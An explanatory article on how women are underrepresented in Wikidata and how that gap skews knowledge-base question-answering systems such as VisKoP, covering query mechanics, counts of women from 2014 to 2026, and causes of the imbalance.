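# Gender imbalance in Wikidata and its effect on question answering

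## What Wikidata records about people and how a system answers from it

Wikidata is a free database of facts that volunteers and automated programs edit. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that also hosts Wikipedia, launched it in October 2012, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries on people, countries, films, ideas and much else. It has entries on far more men than women. Zhang and Terveen (2021), in *Quantifying the Gap*, put women's share at about 22%. A program that answers questions by looking things up in Wikidata can count, compare and name only the people it finds there.

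Arthur Ashkin, Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics, according to the Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Strickland, Donna Theo*. Strickland has a record in Wikidata. If she had none, a program asked how many people shared the prize could read the question correctly, search the database without error and still answer "two". *VisKoP* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) warned that missing women could bias the answers of its own question-answering system, which runs on Wikidata data.

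### Items, properties and statements

Each record in Wikidata is an item that stands for one thing, such as a person, a planet, the 1988 Summer Olympics or love. Every item has a permanent identifier beginning with Q. Wikidata's *Help:Items* uses Marie Curie, Q7186, as its worked example for new editors. Her item opens with a label (her most commonly used name), a one-line description that distinguishes her from anyone with the same name, and aliases such as Maria Salomea Skłodowska. Each of these appears in as many languages as volunteers have filled in.

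What a query mostly works on sits further down the page, in the statements. A statement is one recorded fact about the item, made of a property and a value. Properties have identifiers too, beginning with P. Three of the statements about Curie look like this:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| instance of (P31) | human (Q5) |
| sex or gender (P21) | female (Q6581072) |
| occupation (P106) | physicist; chemist |

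The top line identifies the item as a person. To find all people, a program collects every item with that line, and to find all women, it also requires the line below. A property can have several values, as occupation does here. A statement can also have a qualifier, which adds detail about when or how the fact holds. Strickland's Nobel Prize, for instance, has the year 2018 attached. Because many values are themselves items, the database forms a web of links, which is why the literature often calls such a knowledge base a "knowledge graph".

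Editors do not have to fill in every property. In a copy of Wikidata made in October 2019, Zhang and Terveen found 5,477,414 items marked as human. Just under 46% of them also had a sex or gender, an occupation, a date of birth and a country of citizenship. A query that relied on all four properties would have missed the rest. A person can therefore be left out of an answer either because she is a missing entity, with no item in the knowledge base that the system uses, or because her item lacks a statement that the query needs.

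### Who can have an item

At least in its written rules, Wikidata sets a low bar for inclusion. Under the rule in *Help:Items* as it stood in March 2022, a thing qualifies if it has a page on Wikipedia or a sister site, if it is clearly identifiable and editors can describe it from "serious and publicly available references", or if it fills a structural need, for example because other items have to point to it.

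Wikipedia has stricter inclusion rules than Wikidata. Its notability guideline rules out a separate article on any topic that lacks reliable, independent sources, and the standard in its guideline for people, *Notability (people)*, is significant coverage in several such sources. A chemist whose career is recorded only in a staff directory and a library catalogue would probably not qualify for a Wikipedia article but could still have a Wikidata item.

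Zhang and Terveen read the Wikidata rule more strictly than this, as requiring a person to be notable. They argued that if having an item signals that somebody matters, people may take the lack of one as a sign that somebody doesn't. The rule, which dates from 2013, may change. Wikidata's weekly summary for 5 January 2026 announced a public discussion on reforming it, and a second round was still open as of the 2 March summary.

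The difference between the two rules matters because a system's builders can bring Wikipedia's rule back in without meaning to. For VisKoP, Yao and colleagues kept only the Wikidata entities that have a Wikipedia page, which left 6,284,269. The chemist from the staff directory would be in Wikidata but not in VisKoP. Which people a system can name depends more on the subset it queries than on the database that subset came from.

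### Who uses it

Some of the fact boxes beside Wikipedia articles take their contents from Wikidata. Beyond the Wikimedia sites, Zhang and Terveen list Google, the question-and-answer site Quora and the music database MusicBrainz as users of Wikidata, and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa have also drawn on it. It is hard to tell how much of any given Google answer comes from Wikidata, because Google publishes no official documentation of how its Knowledge Graph works.

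More recently, developers have begun connecting databases like Wikidata to language models and chatbots to make their output more factual, as Kraft and Usbeck (2022) describe in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs. In October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that does most of Wikidata's development, opened a search service that takes plain-language requests and matches them to items by meaning. The service supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside data, so a chatbot can look people up in Wikidata without anybody writing a formal query.

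### From a question to a query

Knowledge-base question answering (KBQA) means using a knowledge base to answer questions asked in ordinary language. The most common method turns the question into a query, a formal instruction that selects, filters, counts or ranks items, and then runs it. The effect of a person's absence from the knowledge base is easiest to see in this kind of query.

The system first has to identify the items the question is about, and this can be difficult. Yao and colleagues gave their testers the question "What award did Lawrence win for The Hunger Games?", where a bare surname has to be linked to the actor Jennifer Lawrence. Another question was about how many video games Sony published in 2020. The right item is Sony Interactive Entertainment, but the knowledge base also has an item for Sony itself, and the testers could rarely find the right one.

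Next comes the translation. VisKoP uses BART, a language model that its builders trained further on KQA Pro, a collection of questions paired with their queries. The model writes its queries in KoPL (short for "knowledge oriented programming language"), which has 26 operators. Each does one small job and hands its result to the next. A KoPL program for the Nobel question could run like this:

```
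Find(Nobel Prize in Physics)
Relate(award received, backward)
QFilterYear(point in time, 2018, =)
FilterConcept(human)
Count()
```

Find fetches the item for the prize. Relate follows the "award received" links backward, because they run from the winners to the prize. QFilterYear keeps the links with a qualifier dated 2018. FilterConcept removes anything that isn't a human, which makes no difference here but would for the Peace Prize, since organisations have won it. Count returns the number of items left.

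Changing the last operator in the chain changes the question it answers. SelectAmong picks the item with the largest or smallest value of an attribute, so replacing Count with SelectAmong, set to "date of birth" and "largest", would give the youngest winner. The Verify operators compare a value with a given one and return yes or no, as in the VisKoP test question "Is China more than 9.7 million square kilometres in size?" Two more operators join separate chains: And keeps the items that both chains found, and Or keeps the items that either found.

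SPARQL, the language of Wikidata's own public query service, does the same work in another style. The writer lists the conditions, and the engine decides in what order to check them:

```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?person) AS ?winners) WHERE {
  ?person wdt:P31 wd:Q5 .       # instance of: human
  ?person p:P166 ?award .       # has an "award received" statement
  ?award ps:P166 wd:Q38104 .    # its value: Nobel Prize in Physics
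  ?award pq:P585 ?date .        # its qualifier: a point in time
  FILTER(YEAR(?date) = 2018)
}
```

The words that begin with a question mark are blanks. The engine finds every way of filling them that satisfies all the lines at once, then counts the different people it found. The count is two if Strickland has no item, because nothing can fill the blank for her. It is also two if she has an item but nobody has entered the prize, because the line requiring the Nobel Prize in Physics fails for her. If somebody entered the prize without the year, the count is still two because the line requiring a point in time fails.

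After the query runs, the system only has to present the result as a name, a number or a full sentence. KoPL also keeps each operator's output, so a VisKoP user can open the step before Count and see the names that were counted.

A system can answer wrongly even when the knowledge base contains everything it needs. Yao and colleagues show their own system failing on "How many countries share borders with both Germany and France?" The program returned 17 because the model got one of the relations wrong and wrote Or where it needed And. A user who notices such an error can correct the query. If an entity is missing, rewriting the query does not add it, and Yao and colleagues concede that finding the correct answer becomes extremely difficult when the knowledge base lacks what the question needs.

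### Systems that rank candidates

Some KBQA systems answer questions without using a query. They extract the part of the knowledge base around the items in the question, then score each entity in it by how well it seems to fit. Yao and colleagues call this the information-retrieval approach and contrast it with their own.

The two approaches fail differently when an item is missing. Mourou was Strickland's doctoral adviser. Suppose a user asks which of Mourou's doctoral students won a Nobel Prize. A query looks for an item that has Mourou as adviser and a Nobel Prize as award. Without Strickland's item, it returns nothing, which gives the user at least a hint that something is wrong. A ranking system scores the items near Mourou's, and some item will always score highest. Unless the designers have set a minimum score for answering, the user gets the name of another student or of somebody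 else.

When a person's item is missing a statement, a query that requires that statement drops the person, but a ranking system can still score them highly on the remaining evidence. Ranking doesn't help people who have no item, because they never become candidates.

### What a gap in the data means

The earlier query correctly returned "two" because two items in the database met its conditions. What this implies about how many people actually won depends on how one interprets missing records. On the closed-world reading, anything the knowledge base does not record is false, so exactly two people won. On the open-world reading, anything it does not record is unknown, so the result shows only that at least two people won.

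Wikidata's format fits the open-world reading better. According to Wikidata's glossary, an editor can enter "no value" or "unknown value" in place of an ordinary value. For example, "spouse: no value" records that Elizabeth I of England never married, while "unknown value" suits a person whose mother's name no source gives. Leaving the property off makes neither claim. Editors can only add these markers to an existing item, so they cannot use them to record that a physicist is missing from Wikidata.

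The engine returns "two" rather than "at least two" because Count returns the size of the set produced by the previous step, and that set has no record of who should be in it. SPARQL's COUNT works the same way. The closed-world reading enters afterwards, when the system presents a fact about its database as the answer to a question about the Nobel Prize.

The closed-world reading is right for short, famous lists. Yao and colleagues also had their testers find out how many countries the European Union has, and the answer is 27, not "at least 27". The reading can fail for long lists that nobody has checked in full, and most lists of people are like that. Their accuracy depends on the coverage rate, which is the share of the people who belong in a category that the knowledge base contains. If a knowledge base holds 80 of the 100 women who belong in some category, even a faultless query will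 count at most 80. If it also holds 80 of the 100 men, both counts are wrong but the comparison between them is still right. If the coverage rate is lower for women than for men, the comparison is wrong too, and we cannot tell from the overall ratio of women to men in Wikidata whether that has happened.

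## How many women and men Wikidata contains

Three counts taken between 2014 and 2026 put women's share of the people in Wikidata at 15.6%, about 22% and 28.71%. Some of this rise is probably real, but the counts cover different sets of people and don't all use the same denominator, so they don't reliably show that the share nearly doubled in twelve years.

### The counts from 2014, 2019 and 2026

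In *Gender Gap Through Time and Space*, Klein and Konieczny (2015) used Wikidata to build the Wikipedia Gender Index (WIGI), which tracks women's share of biographies by birth year, country and language. Their copy of the database, from 14 October 2014, contained 2,561,999 people. Of these, 13.9% were women, 75.7% were men and 10.3% had no recorded gender. Among people with a recorded gender, women's share was 15.6%.

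The October 2019 copy that Zhang and Terveen used had more than twice as many people, about 22% of them women. The newest count is in Kronk's *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026). Kronk downloaded records for 6,505,428 people on 6 August 2026. Of these, 5,222,308 (80.28%) had a recorded gender, and 28.71% of those were women. That makes roughly 1.5 million women and 3.7 million men.

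| Data from | Counted by | People | Women, among people with a recorded gender | Women, among all people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Klein and Konieczny | 2,561,999 | 15.6% | 13.9% |
| October 2019 | Zhang and Terveen | 5,477,414 | – | about 22% |
| August 2026 | Kronk | 6,505,428 | 28.71% | 23.0% |

The 22% is in the last column because Zhang and Terveen describe it as a share of the items that represent people. If their total includes items with no recorded gender, the comparable figure from Kronk's data is 23.0%, and women's share has barely changed since 2019. If their total excludes those items, women's share has risen by almost seven points.

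In the 2014 WIGI count, 99.05% of the people had a page on Wikipedia or a sister site, so it was in effect a count of Wikipedia biographies. The later counts probably include many more people who have a Wikidata item but no article.

### A total that looks too small

Kronk's total is only about a million above the 2019 figure, and it is almost certainly incomplete. A query in *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, slides for a 2022 course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, returned 10,298,074 people. That query also included items marked as a narrower kind of human, and it may have counted some people twice, but neither seems likely to explain a difference of nearly four million.

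The breakdown of items in the University of Edinburgh's *What is Wikidata?*, which at first seems to support Kronk, must date from when the database was much smaller. It lists 6,376,879 people as 8.9% of all items, which implies a total of about 72 million, but the same page gives Wikidata 116.8 million items. If people still made up 8.9% of items, there would be about 10.4 million of them.

Citizenship counts provide another check. In 2019, Zhang and Terveen found 2,513,518 people whose items listed a citizenship, gender, occupation and date of birth. Seven years later, when Wikidata had grown by at least a million people, Kronk found only 2,489,203 with any citizenship listed. Editors do delete statements, but not usually on that scale.

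One possible cause is how Kronk collected the data. Every person in the download had an English label, while only 68.2% had a German one. Volunteers add labels one language at a time, so 100% would be surprising unless the download had dropped everyone without an English label, which a single line in the query could do. If so, the missing people are mostly those whom editors have described only in other languages, and their gender ratio could differ from everybody else's. The 28.71% figure is accurate for the people Kronk downloaded, but it may be some way off for Wikidata as a whole.

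A dashboard that repeated the same count every week would show the trend better, and Humaniki does roughly this. It was formed by merging two older projects, one of them French, and breaks biographies down by language and year of birth, according to the University of Texas Libraries. But it depends on volunteers, who tried to repair it after it broke in April 2022, according to a thread on Wikimedia Phabricator, the bug tracker for Wikimedia software. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (2025) describes another dashboard, which covers 2001 to 2024, but for most attributes its builders could retrieve only about 83% of Wikipedia's data on people.

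The steadiest series of yearly figures covers only the English Wikipedia and comes from WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer group that writes missing biographies of women. The group takes most of its figures from Humaniki. Women's share of biographies was 18.18% at the end of 2019, 20.01% at the end of 2024 and 20.38% on 20 June 2026, when 435,186 of 2,135,812 biographies were of women. The yearly gain shrank from 0.58 percentage points in 2017 to 0.26 in 2025. Women made up 28.33% of the biographies added in 2025, and the overall share cannot rise above that level if the proportion stays the same.

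### People with no recorded gender

Women's and men's shares of all people in Wikidata can also change when existing entries gain a recorded gender. *Wikidata its sex ratio II* (2016), a blog post, compared April 2014 with April 2016. Among people with a recorded gender, women made up 16.9% in 2014 and 16.0% in 2016 by the post's counts, a small decline. The post concluded that the gap had grown substantially, based on shares of all people, where women went from 12% to 15% and men from 57% to 78%. The share of people with no recorded gender fell from 31% to 7% over the same period, which pushed up both percentages.

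In Kronk's data, 1,283,120 people, nearly a fifth of the total, have no gender statement. Women would be 23.0% of everyone in the download if all of these people were men, and 42.8% if all of them were women. Both extremes are very unlikely, but women are 28.71% of the whole group only if the people without a gender statement divide between women and men in the same way as the rest.

Kronk tested whether the people with no recorded gender could be a random sample of everyone and found that they could not. Regressions on 200,000 items suggested that whether a person's gender is missing varies with other recorded facts about them, including how many Wikipedia pages they have and whether they were born after 1900. Statisticians call this pattern "missing at random", although the gaps are not random in the ordinary sense. Where it holds, a researcher can estimate the missing genders from similar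 people whose gender is known. The 28.71% figure does not include this correction. Kronk also notes that the regressions cannot prove the pattern holds. Editors might record men's gender more readily than women's, or the reverse, and nobody could confirm this without knowing the missing values.

### Trans and non-binary people

Wikidata records both sex and gender under a single property, "sex or gender". Its original policy allowed only the values "male", "female" and "intersex", but the community had allowed others by the time of the WIGI study. Klein and Konieczny found 152 people with values other than male or female. These included 89 people listed as "transgender female", 20 as "transgender male", 13 as "intersex" and 7 as "genderqueer", plus one fa'afafine and one kathoey, which are gender identities from Samoa and Thailand. They reported that the 152 made up about 0.0001% of people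 with a known gender, but the correct figure is about 0.007%.

Trans and non-binary people were 0.02% of those with a recorded gender in Kronk's data, or around a thousand people. Kronk points out that Wikidata's current model separates trans women and trans men from the values "female" and "male". A trans woman's item can have "transgender female" (Q1052281) where another woman's has "female" (Q6581072). A program that looks only for "female" will leave her out of any count of women, so the query has to include both values. The numbers are too small to shift the overall percentage, but the choice of values determines whether a trans woman can be the answer to a question about women.

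Most research sets aside gender identities other than male and female. Zhang and Terveen list trans and non-binary people in a table but analyse only men and women. Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025), in *Filling in the Blanks?*, reviewed 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata and concluded that whether the gap extends to other gender identities could not be determined, because studies usually treat gender as binary. Kronk estimated that people outside the male and female categories appear at 0.02 times their expected share. The estimate is weak because many people keep this information private and, as Kronk acknowledges, an audit cannot seek it without invading their privacy.

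### The subset that VisKoP queries

Yao and colleagues counted 339,531 women and 1,458,903 men in the knowledge base behind VisKoP. Women make up 18.9% of the two groups combined.

Women make up 18.9% of the 1,798,434 people in VisKoP, well below Kronk's 28.71%. The difference could come from VisKoP's filter, which kept only entities with a Wikipedia page, or from the date of its copy of Wikidata, which its builders don't give. According to Women in Red, the English Wikipedia had 1,778,126 biographies in January 2021, of which 18.71% were about women. A year later it had 1,865,516, of which 19.11% were about women. VisKoP's figures fall between the two on both measures, so the filter probably required an English Wikipedia page and the data probably date from 2021.

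If so, the date explains little, because women's share of English Wikipedia biographies has risen by only about a percentage point and a half since then. The filter probably matters more. Women's share was 18.18% on the English Wikipedia at the end of 2019 and about 22% in all of Wikidata that October, so keeping only people with an English article would have lowered it by nearly four points. The rest of the gap to 28.71% may have more to do with Kronk's download than with VisKoP.

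This filter would have made almost no difference in 2014, when women were 15.53% of the people on the English Wikipedia and 15.6% of those in Wikidata. It matters now because the two projects include different people, and women tend to make up a larger share when the rules for inclusion are looser. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, looked at Wikipedia editors' lists of the most important topics for an encyclopedia to cover. Women were 11 of the 203 people on one of the shortest lists (5.4%), about 10% of the people on two lists of 10,000 topics, and 16.8% of the 14,645 people on a list of 50,000 topics. The pattern isn't perfect, since women were 8.2% of the people on another short list, but that list includes only nine women.

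Yao and colleagues attributed the gender imbalance in their data to Wikidata and wrote that it "can be solved when Wikidata includes more female entities". That is only partly right, because their filter would still remove any added women who had no Wikipedia page.

### Occupation, birth year and country

Few questions are about people in general. Somebody who asks which physicists worked on a particular problem is drawing on a pool that is 11.20% women, whatever the overall figure is. The shares that Kronk found for other occupations cover almost the whole range:

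| Occupation | Women |
|---|---|
| Military commander | 0.16% |
| Baseball player | 0.60% |
| Mathematician | 10.10% |
| Physicist | 11.20% |
| Computer scientist | 14.80% |
| Opera singer | 50.15% |
| Costume designer | 71.53% |
| Nurse | 81.40% |
| Beauty pageant contestant | 98.44% |

Sport has an outsized effect on the total. Women in Red reproduces a 2023 analysis by Andrew Gray, who counted the English Wikipedia's biographies of living people by decade of birth, both with and without athletes.

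| Born in the | Women, all living people | Women, without athletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| 1960s | 23.0% | 27.8% |
| 1970s | 25.2% | 33.7% |
| 1980s | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| 1990s | 24.5% | 50.5% |

Athletes make up about 85% of the living people born in the 1990s who have an article, and about four in five of those athletes are men. Among the non-athletes in this group, women slightly outnumber men. Questions about young novelists or politicians therefore draw on a much more balanced set of people than questions about young footballers.

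Klein and Konieczny found that women's share was lowest for people born around 1800 and had risen ever more steeply since. They fitted an exponential curve to the share by year of birth, and it reached 50% in February 2034. They suspected that the real curve would level off, and in Gray's figures it has levelled off for people born since 1970, as the flat middle column shows. Humaniki's figures were a little more favourable when the University of Texas Libraries wrote about them, with women making up 23% of biographies for people born in 1963 and 29% for 1983.

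The share of women among a country's biographies does not closely follow women's rights or pay there. Sweden came first in Klein and Konieczny's ranking, with women at 34.5%, followed by South Korea at 34.4%, then the Philippines and Bahrain. On the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality, Sweden was 4th, South Korea 117th and Bahrain 124th. Across all countries, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.31. Klein and Konieczny suspected that some countries' biographies lean towards celebrities, a group in which women are better represented.

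Figures for ethnic groups are less reliable, because only 1.2% of the people in Kronk's data have an ethnic group recorded. Women are 36.5% of those recorded as African American and 18.4% of those recorded as Han Chinese. The Han Chinese figure is hard to reconcile with the 28.1% that Klein and Konieczny found for China twelve years earlier, though the few people whose ethnicity is recorded may not be typical. Kronk also reports the same share of women for Bengali people and Bengali speakers (12.6%), and for Arab people and Arabic speakers (14.8%). It seems unlikely that both pairs match to the decimal by coincidence, so at least one pair may be a mistake.

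Kronk's audit divides a group's share of Wikidata by its share of the world's population, so a score of 1 means proportional coverage. Women as a whole score 0.57. Women from outside Western Europe and North America score 0.11, which would make their share of Wikidata about one-ninth of their share of the world's population.

The score of 0.11 for women from outside Western Europe and North America may be misleading. People from Western Europe and North America hold about 53% of the recorded citizenships, and everybody else holds 47%. If the score covers only people with a recorded citizenship, women would have to be about 10% of those from other regions, which is lower than the 12.6% Kronk gives for Bengali speakers, one of the most male groups in the audit. The score is much more plausible if the total also includes the 62% of people with no citizenship on record. In that case, women are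 about 26% of the people from other regions, not far below their overall share, and much of the apparent shortage comes from missing citizenship statements. Kronk's score of 5.50 for Western Europe and North America also doesn't match the recorded citizenships, since dividing their 53% share by their 14% share of the world's population gives 3.8. Women from the rest of the world are clearly underrepresented, because both their regions and women in general are, but the size of the combined effect is still uncertain.

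## Why Wikidata has fewer women than men

Before a person appears in Wikidata, she has to enter a profession and win some recognition in it, somebody has to publish something about her, and an editor or an import program has to create her item. If a question-answering system keeps only people with a Wikipedia page, she also needs an article that hasn't been deleted. Women can drop out at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. Editors can add women they overlooked, but they can't fix a gap that exists because a profession never admitted women.

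### Entering a profession and winning recognition

Some of the gap is much older than Wikidata. Women make up 0.00% of the Catholic priests in Kronk's data because the Church does not ordain them. Earlier research cited in *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2025) found that women have only 5% to 10% of the available biographies of people born in the 17th and 18th centuries.

In modern professions, women's share falls more gradually, from one rank to the next. Women hold 46.9% of the assistant professorships in biology at leading US research universities, 38.5% of the associate professorships and 30.1% of the full professorships, according to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Publish Less and Are Cited Fewer Times* (2026). Part of that decline probably reflects whom universities hired decades ago. But women in this group also receive fewer citations on average than men who started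 publishing in the same year and have written as many papers. *The gender gap in science* (Holman, Stuart-Fox and Hauser, 2018) estimates that journals invite men to submit papers at about twice the rate they invite women. Citations and invitations probably influence who wins prizes and whom journalists call.

### Who gets written about

Wikidata's editors need public references, and anyone running an import needs a list to import. Both depend on what other people have already published.

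Martel and Villeneuve, in *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources*, found that women were the subjects of about 14% of the biographies in 80 reference works, which have about two million entries in total. The share was 11% in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, 9% in the French *Encyclopædia Universalis* and 3% in the *Biographical Directory of the United States Congress*, and it was 10% or less in 44 of the 80 works. Women were 20.9% of the people in Wikidata in June 2024, so Wikidata is less male than most of the reference works its editors might copy from. For most of these works, Martel and Villeneuve could count only the entries that editors had linked to Wikidata, and they assumed that the linking did not depend on gender.

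The choice of source can also increase the share of entries about women. When editors added 329 entries from the Japanese Canadian Artists Directory, 51.4% of them were about women.

Newer writing is not much more balanced than the old encyclopedias. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* examined 190,350 articles about people in academic journals from 1945 to 2014. At the start of the period, more than 90% were about men. Women's share rose until the 1970s and then stayed at around 20%. Many of these articles are presumably obituaries and tributes, which would lag behind changes in the workforce. But a lag alone wouldn't easily explain why the share stayed flat for four decades.

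Press coverage also leads to further coverage. *Professors in the Media*, by Heiberger, Hofstra and Unger, linked the careers of 2,207 German social science professors to their appearances in newspapers and magazines. According to a summary of the work, *New paper in European Sociological Review* (2025), professors who had already appeared were more likely to appear again, and this advantage was stronger for men. A small early difference in coverage can therefore grow even if no journalist decides to favour men.

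Martel and Villeneuve find it paradoxical that Wikipedia requires reliable sources partly to keep out its editors' biases, yet this requirement lets in the biases of the sources. The problem is probably smaller in Wikidata, which has a looser rule on sources.

### Wikidata compared with the workforce and with award lists

To find out whether Wikidata's editors widen the gap, researchers have to compare Wikidata with a list of people that its editors didn't make. Zhang and Terveen did this for the United States. Their 2019 copy of Wikidata had 141,562 US citizens born since 1950 whose items gave a gender and an occupation, and 24.2% of them were women.

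Matching these people to official statistics was difficult. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics groups athletes, coaches and umpires into one category, which corresponds to 42 occupations in Wikidata. Of the 133 occupations with more than 100 people, only seven matched a single official category. Zhang and Terveen used the five academic ones: chemists, computer scientists, economists, psychologists and sociologists.

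Zhang and Terveen compared women's share of each profession in Wikidata with women's share of the people working in that profession in 2019. They also compared it with women's share of those who had won awards since 1980 from the profession's main society, such as the American Chemical Society. They used the awards as a record of whom each profession considers notable, without assuming that the awards were fair.

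Women's share in Wikidata was well below their share of the workforce but close to their share of the award winners. The difference between Wikidata and the award lists was not significant (paired t-test, p = 0.414).

This result gives little reason to believe there is a real difference between the two shares, but it doesn't rule one out. The test takes the difference in each of the five professions and compares the average difference with how much the differences vary. If there were really no difference, chance would produce an average at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.414). With only five pairs, that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval about six times as wide as the average difference itself. For example, if Wikidata's shares were two percentage points below those of the award lists on average, the interval would run from about eight points below to four points above.

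Zhang and Terveen argued that five professions were enough because women's shares in the two sources were highly correlated (r = 0.923). A high correlation does make a paired test more sensitive, but it shows only that professions with a higher share of women on the award lists tend to have a higher share in Wikidata. The correlation would be 1 even if Wikidata had half the award lists' share of women in every profession. To support a claim of equality, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference is negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that range.

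In a second, more direct comparison, Zhang and Terveen estimated the coverage rate by searching Wikidata for each award winner by name. They found more than 90% of the economists but only about 40% of the chemists. The difference between women and men was not significant in any profession, and in four of the five they found a higher proportion of the women.

They counted a winner as present only if the search returned exactly one person with the right profession. A chemist whose item said only "researcher" would have counted as absent, and they found some items like this that they couldn't confidently identify. The 40% therefore combines missing entities with missing statements. Award winners are the people Wikidata is most likely to include, so equal coverage of female and male winners doesn't establish whether coverage is equal for people who never won anything.

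Zhang and Terveen also compared the quality of about 1,600 items on people in these professions, around 1% of their American sample. A Wikimedia program that predicts quality ratings gave women's items an average of 2.11 out of 4 and men's 2.13. The numbers of labels, descriptions, links to other Wikimedia sites, revisions and editors did not differ significantly either. However, women's items had fewer statements, with an average of 18.35 compared with 19.74 for men's (p = 0.01).

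Zhang and Terveen concluded that the items were of equal quality, but women's items had about 7% fewer statements, a difference that matters more for question answering than the other measures do. The comparison did not adjust for age, so one possible reason is that the women were younger on average and had fewer jobs and prizes to record. Zhang and Terveen also cite a 2018 study by Hollink and colleagues, which likewise found only a small difference in the amount of information recorded about female and male members of the European Parliament.

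### The mix of professions

Even if Wikidata covered women and men equally within every profession, it could still be overwhelmingly male. The overall share depends on two things, how many people each profession contributes and how many of those are women:

**overall share of women = sum over all professions of (the profession's share of all people × women's share of the profession)**

In a database split evenly between American football players, 0.17% of whom are women, and actors, 48.88% of whom are women, the overall share of women would be 0.5 × 0.17% + 0.5 × 48.88%, or about 24.5%. This is almost exactly the share in Zhang and Terveen's sample, and it would arise even if the database omitted no women.

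The percentages come from the sample itself, where these were the eight largest occupations:

| Occupation | People | Women |
|---|---|---|
| American football player | 16,090 | 0.17% |
| Actor | 12,706 | 48.88% |
| Politician | 8,083 | 23.15% |
| Basketball player | 8,019 | 13.02% |
| Baseball player | 7,413 | 0.22% |
| Association football player | 4,386 | 14.46% |
| Singer | 4,148 | 45.59% |
| Writer | 3,391 | 40.87% |

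Players of the four sports make up about a quarter of the sample, and fewer than 5% of them are women. Without these players, women's share of the sample would be about 31% instead of 24.2%, assuming that few people played more than one of the sports.

The mix of occupations also explains part of the apparent progress among younger people. Women made up 20% to 25% of the sample for most birth years from 1950 to 1990, but 41.78% for 2000. The four sports supplied nearly 46% of people born from 1986 to 1990, and actors just under 9%. Among those born from 1996 to 2000, the three largest sports supplied less than 29%, while actors and singers supplied more than 23%. Singers become famous young, and the 2000 figure is based on fewer than 300 people.

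Zhang and Terveen describe editors as over-sampling male-dominated professions. This is clearly true relative to the workforce. The sample has 16,090 American football players and 168 people listed as chemists, although the country employs far more chemists than professional football players. Over-sampling is harder to prove relative to what people publish, because newspapers report on football players every week and sports databases list them by the thousand in a form that is easy to import.

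Zhang and Terveen suggest that editors' interests also contribute to the gap. Earlier research on volunteer projects found that contributors tend to write about what interests them, a pattern called self-focus bias. If most of Wikidata's editors are men, this bias could shift the mix of professions towards male-dominated ones. A 2023 Wikimedia Foundation survey, which Martel and Villeneuve cite, found that about 13% of Wikipedia's editors across all languages were women and about 4% were people of other genders.

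That survey doesn't settle the matter for Wikidata. Zhang and Terveen had no figures on the gender of Wikidata's editors and left the question to future research. Automated programs also add much of the content, but people choose which databases the programs import. A program that copies a list of baseball players will add almost no women, even if it copies the list accurately.

### Biology professors on Wikipedia

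Wikipedia provides the clearest evidence that editors' choices can change women's coverage. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar (2026) searched the English Wikipedia for 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of 146 US research universities. They found articles on 197 of the women (9.36%) and 278 of the men (7.47%), so the women were 25% more likely to have one (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*).

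Men were significantly more likely than women to have an article until 2018, and the difference reversed in 2022. Volunteers are probably responsible for much of this change. *Women in blue?*, Bayer and Czarking0's (2026) review of the study, reports that editors affiliated with Women in Red created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015.

The difference is larger than the 25% figure among full professors. At that rank, 19.42% of the women had an article, compared with 12.66% of the men, so the women were about 53% more likely to have one. Women make up a smaller share of this rank, where articles are most common, which lowers their overall rate. This is the same kind of mix effect as with football players and actors.

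Among researchers with articles, women had fewer publications and citations than men. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar took this to mean that men now need a stronger research record to get an article. But women receive fewer citations for the same number of papers, so equal citation counts may not mean equal achievement.

This contradicts much of the earlier research. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of studies of Wikipedia, reports that women are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men. *Traces Of Unequal Entry Requirement For Illustrious People On Wikipedia* analysed the links between biographies of historical figures and also found that women faced a higher bar, though it was falling. Change over time may partly explain the conflict, since the biology study also found men ahead in the earlier years.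 Its figures for those years are less certain because they cover only people who were still on the faculty in 2024.

Biology may not be an exception. Bayer and Czarking0 also review a survey by Spagert and colleagues (2026) of 1,839 professors in Germany. Women in science and technology were more likely than their male colleagues to have an article on the German Wikipedia, and there was no difference in other fields.

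Neither study covered Wikidata. New Wikipedia biographies of women should also add women to Wikidata, but a professor without a Wikipedia article may already have a Wikidata item, so Wikidata may not have the same differences in coverage.

### What share should women have?

Women were 36.1% of the biology professors in the US study and 41.5% of those with a Wikipedia article. Their share of the articles was therefore higher than their share of the professors, though still below half.

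A 41.5% share of women is below parity, the benchmark Kronk uses for Wikidata as a whole. This benchmark measures the whole gap between the database and the population, including the effects of exclusion that ended centuries ago, so a shortfall doesn't establish who is to blame.

Koren objects that parity is the wrong target for any selective reference work. A list of the 50 most influential people in history would be mostly men, while a list of all 117 billion people who have ever lived would be about half women. Extrapolating from Wikipedia editors' lists of important topics, Koren estimates that roughly 25% of the biographies in an encyclopedia with two million of them should be about women. Koren calls the method "rather pseudo-scientific", and it also relies on editors to judge importance. Huq and Ciampaglia cite research on one set of these lists that identified only 56 women among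 the 794 editors in the discussions.

Compared with their share of the workforce, women are overrepresented among biologists with articles but underrepresented in Wikidata in the five professions Zhang and Terveen studied. Their underrepresentation there suggests a cause that acted after women entered the profession, but that cause could be in promotions, prizes, press coverage or editing.

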